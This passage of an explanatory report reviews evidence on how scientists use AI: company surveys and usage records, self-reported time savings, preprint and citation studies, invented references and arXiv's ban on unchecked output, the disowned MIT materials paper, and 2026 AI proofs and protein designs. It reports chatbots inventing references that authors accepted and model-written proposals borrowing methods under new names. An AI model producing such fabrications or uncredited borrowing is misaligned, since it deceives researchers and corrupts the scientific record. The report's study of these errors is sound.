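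OpenAI's figures are more informative about how scientists divide the work with AI. In about 36% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had, in 35% they asked for help with a specific question of their own, and in only 23% they asked it to propose research questions. The rest didn't fit any group. Liao and colleagues add that scientists often let AI propose what to investigate while they are still looking for a direction, but usually supply the question themselves once they are working on a particular project.

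Those 23% are the main concern if many laboratories are getting the same suggestions. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity whom 许 quotes, fears that researchers will crowd into the same popular topics, and the scientists in Google's survey reported a tilt towards safer questions. But they also reported more insights from other fields, which is evidence against this narrowing. Liao says it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers or what comes of them.

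### Hours saved, by the scientists' own estimate

Scientists in Google's survey estimated that AI saves them just under seven hours a week, and said they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half of them use AI every day. OpenAI's respondents estimated that without AI, their work would have taken about 1.9 times as long to do to the same standard. They estimated that coding would have taken almost three times as long, and coming up with ideas twice as long.

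The two estimates are compatible if AI helps with only part of the week's work. If a task that now takes an hour would have taken 1.9 hours without AI, AI saves 0.9 hours on it, so it would save about seven hours over eight hours of such work. By Anthropic's estimate, research takes up about 18 hours of a 50-hour week. If AI saved time at that rate on all of it, scientists would save over 16 hours a week. Google's respondents reported less than half of that. Google's and OpenAI's respondents were different people, but the comparison suggests that the 1.9 figure applies to the work people give to AI, not to their research as a whole.

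All of these savings are self-reported. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted them when *Nature* asked, because people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. METR's study gives good reason to take this doubt seriously, since its programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If scientists overrated the help by the same proportion, their 1.9-fold gain would be about 1.3-fold. That would still be useful, but there is no particular reason to expect the same error from scientists using much better tools.

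It's also unclear whether people subtract the time they spend checking AI's work from the time they say it saves. About 45% of OpenAI's respondents said that having to check or correct the answers limited the answers' value, and Google's respondents also reported spending substantial time on this. A physicist who remembers that ChatGPT wrote her script in two minutes may forget the half hour she spent debugging it the next day.

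Agents may make this checking harder. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports that Claude worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73.3% of Claude Science sessions on biology and biomedicine, compared with 23.7% of sessions in ordinary Claude. A user who hands over a whole analysis has fewer chances to notice a mistake along the way and more to read at the end.

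In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), twelve AI researchers split into three teams, and each team tried to produce an empirical paper in one session using its choice of several AI tools. They found AI useful for reviewing literature, refining ideas and carrying out a plan they had already specified. But they struggled to absorb, verify and combine its output before the deadline. The participants were volunteers from a single organisation, so the study suggests what can go wrong but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

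### Forecasts and scenarios

In an OpenAI survey, 98% of scientists said they expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) describes the question behind this figure. OpenAI asked 250 people who had signed up for free AI to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and to say when it would come with AI. All but six said sooner. About half thought that some discoveries would come three to six years earlier, which would mean progress at 1.4 to 2.5 times the normal pace. The 98% measures the respondents' optimism, since the question was about a single imagined discovery and almost any help would justify answering "sooner".

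About 40% of Anthropic's respondents believed that models would be able to carry out entire research projects on their own by 2030, and about 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it would never happen.

Anthropic also built an economic model of how much more research scientists could produce on the same budget. In the model, if everyone widely adopted AI with its present abilities, output would rise by a factor of 2.02 in statistics, 1.96 in computer science and 1.41 in chemistry. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output would rise by a factor of 15 to 16 in fields such as computing, mathematics and statistics, and by a factor of three to four in biology, chemistry and materials science, where scientists spend about 40% of their time on physical work.

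Anthropic presents these as scenarios, not forecasts. They rest on assumptions about costs, how research divides into tasks, and how much of each task AI can do. The model doesn't fully account for spending on equipment and materials, or account at all for the quality of the hypotheses.

Under the bottleneck rule, the gain depends heavily on how much work is assumed to remain. If most of the work becomes instant, a 16-fold gain requires that only about 6% of it remains. If 12% remained, because somebody had to check the results or persuade a funder, the gain would halve. If 40% of laboratory scientists' work stayed as it is, the rule would allow them at most 2.5 times the output. Anthropic's figure is higher, presumably because its model lets scientists change their mix of work, for example by analysing much more thoroughly which experiments are worth running. The 16-fold figure is therefore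 best read as a reflection of how little of the work in computing and mathematics is physical, which few people would dispute. It is not evidence that AI is about to do the non-physical work, although the proofs of autumn 2026 have made this much easier to believe of mathematics than it was a year earlier.

### What happens when the users aren't volunteers

People who are keen on AI use it more, praise it more and are more likely to answer surveys about it. The scientists OpenAI studied had applied for free access, and most of the 528 people Anthropic surveyed were active users in the life and health sciences. Anthropic's respondents ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as most important for research results, followed by gathering data. But the Claude sessions came from everyone who used Claude for research, including many people in computing, where gathering data may matter much less.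 The difference between what scientists value and what they ask Claude for is therefore partly due to the survey and the sessions covering different groups of scientists.

Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). While 81% of respondents had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using agents that often was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names, and junior researchers used them far more than tenured professors.

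The agent users had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, and had started about 10% more empirical projects. Lyttelton and colleagues warned that the early adopters may have been more productive all along.

Their later experiment supports the warning. The 400 researchers randomly assigned to receive Claude Code from Anthropic started 14% more projects than the control group, but after six months they had not posted more papers. Researchers who had chosen to use agents on their own were ahead on working papers within a similar period, which suggests that much of their lead came from the kind of researchers they were rather than from the agents.

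Free access made researchers modestly more likely to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25% in the control group), analysis (42% against 35%) and robustness checks (39% against 28%). If these extra users, about one researcher in ten, had accounted for the whole 14% rise in projects, each would have had to more than double the number of projects they started. More plausibly, many people who would have used a chatbot anyway got further with an agent. By October, regular use of agents among the social scientists in the study had doubled to 40%, so here too it is becoming hard to find a control group that doesn't use them.

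The March survey and the usage records also differ on writing. In the survey, editing prose was the second most common use, after coding, but only a third of the social scientists who used AI said they had ever had it draft prose. In Anthropic's records from August and September, drafting a manuscript was the most common task, at 18.6% of Claude sessions and 11.1% of Claude Code sessions. The two groups work in different fields, and the model that sorted the sessions may have counted heavy editing as drafting. Some respondents may also prefer not to admit that they use AI to draft. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told *Nature* that most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but that few authors declare it.

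Usage records can also show uses that a survey might miss. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, though many journals restrict or forbid the use of AI for this in peer review. Some of these scientists may have been assessing their own drafts.

### Surveys by people who don't sell AI

All these surveys come from companies that sell AI to scientists. That doesn't make them wrong, and some results are unflattering, such as the 45% who find that checking limits the value of ChatGPT. The bigger problem is what the companies choose to ask. None of the three autumn studies tested whether the AI's answers were right, which decides the net benefit of an analysis. The results also appear in advertising. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* reports that 91% of the scientists the company interviewed want more AI in their research and that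 79% named trust and reliability as the main obstacle, then offers Claude Science as the solution.

Researchers with no product to sell have found broadly similar habits but less enthusiasm. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed sociologists who had published in the field's journals. They mostly used AI to revise, edit, summarise and translate their own work. They said it saved them time, but they had little trust in its output. The academic publisher Wiley's 2025 survey found that many more researchers used AI than a year earlier, and that more of them worried about invented content.

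These independent surveys also measure perceived time savings, because they rely on people to remember how long a job took. The technical workers METR surveyed claimed even larger gains than OpenAI's scientists did, with a median speedup of three times, although METR doesn't sell a chatbot.

Outside researchers would learn more from AI companies' usage records than from another questionnaire. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the analyses AI laboratories publish "often answer the lab's questions", while public collections of chats lean towards casual use. In a pilot, it let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic collected the data and the groups analysed the results. The studies weren't specifically about scientists, but the same arrangement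 could be used to count how often a scientist comes back a week later to fix an analysis that Claude had called finished.

### Common uses and important steps

Scientists use AI most for reading, analysis and writing, and less for finding ideas and gathering data, the steps Anthropic's respondents consider most important. But help with a less important step can be more valuable. Ideas take up 7.1% of research time and writing takes up 16.0%, so an AI that halved writing time would save more time than one that made ideas instant. And a scientist who already has more hypotheses than she can test, as many in Google's survey do, gains little from another one.

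The sceptic has a better case on quality. If AI led a scientist to a much better question, that could be worth more than all the hours it saves her on proofreading, but neither session counts nor surveys of time saved would measure it. Nor would they measure the harm if she chose a worse question because a model made it sound promising. The two blind studies by Si and colleagues suggest that scientists are right to be choosy about the ideas they accept, though those studies used models from 2024.

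The usage records give limited support to the claim that AI is more useful for research than for eye-catching generation. Scientists have access to the same picture and video generators as everyone else, and their research use of AI is overwhelmingly plain work on text, code and data. But the three companies included only research use in their studies, so their figures can't be used to compare the two. The argument about chatbots also tends to leave out specialised models, which predict things like protein structures or the weather and provide a large part of the help that scientists get from AI. Codreanu and colleagues report that the scientists they surveyed used these models about as much as coding assistants. The scientists used language models for analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and for generating or classifying data.

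## What publication records show

Scientists' own estimates of the time AI saves them are hard to check, but their papers are public, with dates, authors and citations. Outside researchers can therefore look for changes in what scientists publish after they start using AI. It is hard to find out who uses it, since few authors say so.

### Detecting AI use from abstracts

Vocabulary is one clue to how much of a text came from a language model, because models use some words much more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 9% of model-written ones (made-up figures). If 3% of the sentences in a batch contain the word, about a quarter of the batch probably came from a model, since (3 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1) = 0.25.

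Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, applied this idea to many words at once. They took abstracts posted before ChatGPT existed, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and recorded how often each word occurred in the two versions. For each later abstract, they estimated α, the share of sentences that a model had written or altered, by finding the value that best fit the abstract's words. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if α was above 10%.

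An abstract has only a few sentences, so the estimate for any one paper is unreliable, though the estimates correlated fairly well (0.64) with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector. The method also detects only help with writing. It would miss a biologist who has an agent write all her analysis code but writes her own abstract, while one who only has a chatbot fix her English may be counted as a user.

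### More preprints after adoption

Kusumegi and colleagues collected about 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). They followed 168,553 authors who had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021, and dated each author's adoption of AI to their first AI-assisted paper. They excluded papers on AI itself because that field was growing quickly anyway.

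The team then compared the change in adopters' output with the change in other authors' output over the same period. If adopters went from 2 papers a year to 2.6 while the others fell from 2 to 1.9, the estimated rise would be (2.6 ÷ 2) ÷ (1.9 ÷ 2) − 1, or about 37%. The overall estimate leaves out the month of adoption, because adopters by definition posted a paper that month.

| Repository | Estimated rise in preprints | Extra preprints a year, simpler model | Average preprints in 2022 |
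|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 0.55 | 1.83 |

The simpler model suits this kind of data less well, but it shows how uncertain the size of the effect is. On SSRN, 0.55 extra papers on top of 1.83 is a rise of about 30%, half the main estimate. The direction is more consistent, as output rose after adoption in all 86 arXiv fields with at least 200 authors in the sample.

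The rise was largest among authors who probably find writing in English hardest. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, it was 89.3% on bioRxiv and 88.9% on SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was 40.0% and 46.2%. Software inferred ethnicity from names with about 85% accuracy, and the errors probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Similarly, in the experiment with emailed feedback on preprints, the extra revisions came mainly from authors in countries where English isn't an official language.

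These are counts of preprints, so they don't show whether each paper contains as much as before. An author who used to write one long paper may now write two short ones.

### Polished writing as a sign of quality

Before ChatGPT, it took effort to write a dense, precise abstract, so a reviewer could treat one as weak evidence that the authors had been careful. Kusumegi and colleagues used sentence and word length to measure how complex each abstract was, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted.

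The same reversal appeared with promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for about 7,200 papers submitted to the ICLR machine learning conference, so it doesn't depend on how long a preprint had been waiting for publication. Kusumegi and colleagues think complex AI-written language often disguises weak work. Another possible explanation is that authors who leave a model's elaborate sentences unedited take less care with everything else. Either way, editors who skim for good prose will now be misled more often. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely on authors' reputations instead, which would hurt the newcomers and non-native speakers who gained most from AI.

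### Individual success and the range of topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) cover AI in a much broader sense in a larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. Its classifications agreed well with expert labels on a sample of papers (an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1). It identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total.

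Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Among scientists who began as junior researchers, AI users first led a project after an average of 7.33 years, 1.37 years sooner than non-users.

Only part of this concerns research assistance. The most common methods in the AI papers include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique that many people wouldn't call AI. A geologist who classified rock samples with a neural network in 2017 counts as an AI user, but one who has ChatGPT find her sources and debug her code doesn't unless her abstract mentions it. Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and got similar results, but the period was too short to repeat the career analysis.

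They also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They measured the range in four steps:

1. A model turns each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together.
2. The researchers draw 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline and find their average position, c.
3. They measure the distance from c to the farthest paper, max‖p − c‖, where p is a paper's position. They call this distance the knowledge extent.
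4. They repeat this 1,000 times, do the same for papers without AI, and compare the medians.

The AI papers' median extent was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers. Hao and colleagues describe this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but they didn't compare science before AI with science after it. If geologists add a hundred AI papers about earthquakes and drop no other topics, the AI papers will be tightly clustered while geology as a whole covers as much as before. Some of the clustering may come from wording, since abstracts that all mention neural networks will look more alike even when their subjects differ.

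Science would cover a narrower range of topics if scientists moved to those that suit AI. There is some evidence for this, because AI use is higher on topics with plenty of data, and the correlation between the two rose from 0.24 in the early decades to 0.43 since 2023. But the measure of data abundance is how often titles and abstracts use words such as "data", which AI papers may use more anyway.

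Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They suggest that researchers crowd around popular results, take little notice of each other, and sometimes duplicate work. This resembles Messeri and Crockett's warning that researchers might test only the hypotheses that suit AI tools.

*Claims about AI and science* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether the narrowing has to be bad and advises readers to treat the figures as specific to their context. Hao and colleagues themselves accept that overlapping work may help scientists replicate findings and turn them into practical solutions.

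*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were, on average, cited more and more novel in what they studied and how they combined earlier knowledge. The difference depended on how researchers used AI, and papers that adapted it to the problems of their own field did well on both measures. This result and the *Nature* study's can both be right, because each paper in a group may be unusual while the group as a whole stays in a small area. Both studies leave out most everyday help from chatbots, which doesn't appear in publication records.

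The best evidence on chatbots comes from what people read. Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and the timing was unrelated to any one reader's habits. Kusumegi and colleagues used arXiv's access logs to compare visitors who came from Bing with those who came from Google, before and after the change. Bing users' visits to books rose by 26.3% relative to Google users', and the works they opened were about two months newer. Authors who had adopted AI for writing also cited slightly newer and less famous work than before. These small shifts are evidence against the fear that AI search would send everyone to the same well-known papers.

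### Do productive scientists adopt AI first?

Like the social scientists who took up coding agents early, the AI users in these records may have been more productive before they used AI. The *Nature* comparison is especially vulnerable to this problem because it counts anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user. If 0.75% of papers were AI papers, spread at random, a scientist with 10 papers would have about a 7% chance of being counted as an AI user, and one with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. Prolific scientists would then be overrepresented among AI users even if AI had no effect on productivity.

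Hao and colleagues partly controlled for who adopts AI by comparing 11,019 scientists who first used it in their third year with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. In their tenth year, the AI users published 9.61% more papers and received 24.45% more citations. These gaps are far smaller than the threefold and nearly fivefold headline differences, which probably reflect who adopts AI much more than what AI does for them.

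Even the smaller gaps may overstate AI's effect. Scientists with similar records can differ in ambition, funding and colleagues. Scientists who go on to publish more also have more chances to write an AI paper, so the group that never used AI will include many whose output declined. Hao and colleagues write that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

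Kusumegi and colleagues have a stronger design because they compare each author with the same author's past. Talent or ambition can't explain the rise if it stays constant, but another change at the same time could. For example, a chemist who wins a large grant in 2023 may hire three students and publish more, and one of those students may use ChatGPT to help write an abstract.

Another problem is that the comparison group includes authors who posted papers in 2022 and then left research. They can't become adopters, so they lower the non-adopters' average. In the example above, the non-adopters' fall from 2 papers to 1.9 accounts for almost 7 points of the 37% rise. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on how much an author publishes.

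When the researchers required stronger evidence of AI writing before counting someone as an adopter, they found signs that output had started to rise before adoption. They think the stricter rule missed authors' first uses of AI. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if people turned to AI when they were already busy writing papers.

AI probably helped many authors write more papers in 2023 and 2024, especially those working in a second language, but the estimated effect of 36% to 60% is more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic's randomised experiment with coding agents found no rise in papers after six months. The models in the preprint data are also three years old, and AI now helps authors with much more than prose.

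### Invented references

Publication records can also show harm. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is the easiest AI error to count, because anyone can look up the title.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched two large databases for each title, then searched Google Scholar for any they had not found. Some references have always failed such checks because of errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only failures above the pre-ChatGPT rate as invented.

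By August 2025, invented references accounted for 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The estimated total for 2025 was 146,932. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more invented references.

On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references couldn't be found rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which a few references, up to a tenth of the list, couldn't be found rose by 3.6 points. A few people producing junk therefore don't explain the increase. Most of the authors seem to have written otherwise ordinary papers and accepted some of a chatbot's suggested references without looking them up.

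Small teams and authors with few earlier papers were the most likely to cite invented work. These authors' output on arXiv also nearly doubled from the years before 2023 to 2025, relative to that of similar authors. Some of that growth is probably normal for people early in their careers, who may have had no papers in 2022. Zhao and colleagues worry that AI lets inexperienced or careless researchers produce many inaccurate papers.

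An audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues arrived at much lower numbers. According to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026), it found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, out of 97.1 million references it could verify. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the trend:

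| Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated about 8,100 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in three years. Topaz's team identified individual fakes, while Zhao's team estimated a total from the excess of missing titles, which catches more but may include some real works that the databases lack. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article noted that Topaz's audit excluded the roughly 23% of references without a working identifier, where many fakes probably are. The true number is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024.

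One invented reference rarely changes a paper's conclusions. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, though in one paper 18 of the 30 references were invented. But an invented reference shows that the authors skipped a check that takes seconds, so they may well have skipped slower ones, such as reading a real source to see whether it supports their claim. Zhao and colleagues think that citing real sources for claims they don't support is more common than inventing references, and no reliable method exists to count those errors.

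Better tools should reduce invented references. Tay tested 100 references from AI search tools that retrieve real papers and check each citation with ordinary code, and found that these tools almost never invent a reference. They still sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't make.

### How arXiv, journals and conferences have responded

Existing checks catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions get past its moderators, who don't try to audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with references that couldn't be found, and 85.3% of the invented ones were still in the journal versions. They also cite a GPTZero report of 100 invented references in papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025, and a study that found about 300 affected papers at conferences on language processing.

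ArXiv had already begun requiring first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In May 2026 it also announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave examples that include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as a note to fill in the real numbers, according to 404 Media.

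Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that in many cases arXiv will first want to see peer-reviewed papers, and that it typically lifts the restriction after three. He said that rejections had climbed, that submissions held for closer review had climbed faster, and that this puts a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. Raffel expected such a flood of easily made papers at conferences, though a count of rejections can't show how many of the rejected papers AI wrote.

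*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that integrity experts welcomed the ban, but some doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Rules of this kind punish careless authors who leave evidence of AI use, but an author can avoid the ban by having software check every cited title, without reading any of the papers.

Journals have moved more slowly. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in Topaz's audit by February 2026. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with doubtful references to their authors and usually rejects those with many. Two former editors of leading medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on an invented reference and correct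 the rest. His approach is fairer to authors who made a single mistake, but it requires someone to judge each case, and journals have not yet shown that they will do even the simple check.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to settle much of the argument about AI and research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials, supposedly in three waves with teams assigned at random. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The best scientists reportedly gained most because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

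No other study combined random assignment, a working laboratory instead of an artificial task, results that included patents and prototypes as well as papers, and an appealing explanation, which was that AI makes expert judgment more valuable.

The Decoder's *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams* described the paper as a large controlled study. According to Futurism, *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* also covered it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited it.

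On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The university had reviewed the paper internally after people raised concerns, and had asked arXiv to withdraw it, according to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings. ArXiv removed the paper, citing concerns about the data and incomplete ethics approval, according to an editor's note on The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). Toner-Rodgers is no longer at MIT. The university has not published details of its review because of student privacy rules.

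Readers had reasons for caution from the start. The paper had not passed peer review, and it covered a single company that it didn't name, so outsiders couldn't confirm that the experiment had taken place. Kusumegi and colleagues, by contrast, published their data and code, so anyone can recalculate their 36%. Even if every number in the paper had been right, readers could have learned little from it about chatbots that search, write and code, because the tool was a specialised model that proposed chemical structures.

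The paper had so much influence partly because nothing else answered the same question. When only one study supports a conclusion, citing it in ten reports makes the conclusion look better supported without adding any evidence. MIT's statement removes the 44% and 39% figures from the evidence and leaves no randomised estimate to replace them, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists.

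## Discoveries made with AI as evidence

With the MIT materials study excluded, the best-known evidence that AI helps people make discoveries comes from single successes, such as a proof or a new protein. One well-documented success shows that something is possible, but not how often it happens, and the announcement often leaves unclear how much of the work the AI did.

### A proof on the third day

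In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing open since 2008. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of 0s and 1s while reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains how this became a question about polynomials. After a quantum computer has read the string T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with values between 0 and 1 and a degree d of at most 2T. A bit's influence is how much flipping it changes the polynomial's value, on average. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that at least one bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v measures how much the polynomial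 varies. If so, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. It repeatedly reads the most influential remaining bit and stops when none matters much. By then the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can work out the answer for most strings.

PSI's research system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. PSI then had the system work on related problems, and it improved the result twice while doing so.

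People built the system and chose the problem, and David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the effort. The proof also builds on earlier human ideas, which PSI credits to Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he didn't know what role PSI's system had played compared with the model inside it. So the case is excellent evidence that AI can find such a proof, but weak evidence about whether a mathematician would need PSI's system or just the model. Aaronson hadn't yet understood the proof himself, but he believed it because Lean had accepted it and other experts had gone through it.

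### What it means to guide an AI

In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this rule can fail in quadratic fields, the number systems made by adding the square root of a whole number to the fractions. An object called the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistics for class groups. For fields built from the square root of a negative number, they predicted that the average number of class group members that give the neutral element when five copies are combined is exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved the same prediction for three copies in 1971, but for five they couldn't even show that the average had an upper limit.

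According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a system of agents called Cogentic made the discovery under the guidance of Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and DeepMind. That could suggest that Pagano had the idea and the agents filled in the details. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese account of the papers, gives a different order of events:

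1. Cogentic, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, greatly improved a limit that had stood since 2000, then proved that the average is bounded.
2. The human team pushed it to find the exact value. It proved that the average is greater than 1, and then that it is exactly 2.
3. Only at this point had Pagano digested enough of the proof to see the main idea behind it. He turned it into a general method for any odd prime number of copies.
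4. He gave the method back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem, the results in a second paper, and a better limit for seven copies.

Pagano's largest contribution thus came after the proof, when he turned one result into a tool for others. Most descriptions of research help instead have a person supplying the idea and the AI doing the legwork. A reader who saw only the word "guided" would have little idea which of these had happened.

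### Credit for earlier work

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory shows how hard it can be to say what an AI contributed. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that a pure quantum version of it exists mathematically in four dimensions. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, checked OpenAI's material before releasing it to other scientists.

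The committee accepted the result but complained about credit. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that the earlier work the construction rests on is "not properly credited". The missing credit doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who cites the proof as evidence of what AI can do, because finishing a construction that people had nearly completed is a smaller feat than inventing one. Without proper references, only specialists can tell which of these the model did. Gupta and Pruthi found a worse version of this problem in model-written research proposals, which borrowed methods under new names.

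### What a machine check settles

Proofs can win trust quickly because a computer can check them, which also makes them easy to show off. But Douglas and colleagues explain that a computer only settles whether a formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. They spent weeks comparing the definitions in OpenAI's Lean proof with the standard ones. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

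Experts found similar gaps in the 377 proofs OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 accompanying papers because of a misplaced minus sign. At that point about 42% of the papers came with Lean proofs. Johan Commelin, who directs a library of formal mathematics, pointed out that a human expert has to read the Lean code to see whether it states the right theorem, and that some of it appeared to prove less than the paper did. Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton University couldn't name a specific flaw in several papers in his field because they were too vague to check. Fluent but bad literature reviews are hard to check for the same reason, and the problem arose in mathematics wherever a paper had no formal proof.

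Even with these gaps, mathematicians are far better off than most researchers. If a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem and one succeeds, Lean rejects the 99 failures and a person has only one proof to read. In the formula for net benefit, the cost of failure is then mostly the cost of computing, and the chance of an undetected error falls almost to zero.

Now suppose the model offers 100 explanations for an odd survey result, and one is right. The only check is an expert who accepts the right explanation and catches 95% of the wrong ones. She has to consider all 100, and she accepts about five wrong explanations along with the right one, so only about one in six of those she accepts is right.

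This is why mathematics is a poor guide to research help in general. The family historian, the nurse and the café owner have no equivalent of Lean, so they could get much less from the same model than mathematicians do. Mathematics can also make a model look less useful than it is, because most people don't need a result that has eluded experts for decades. A model that fails at a hard theorem may still be good at finding which years of a crew list survive.

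Some everyday research, such as a literature search, can be partly checked. When a model found an old solution to one of the Erdős problems, a mathematician could read the paper and see whether it solved the problem. If the search had found nothing, nobody could have told whether the problem was open or the model had missed the paper.

### Protein designs that come with a count

Laboratories can also check AI's work, but more slowly and expensively than computers can. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described an attempt to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target. Many medicines work by binding to a protein in the body, but a protein that binds is still far from being a drug.

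GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional protein shapes for five targets using reasoning and ordinary code. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. A partner company, Onava, built 322 of the designs and detected binding in 35 (10.9%), including at least one for each target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

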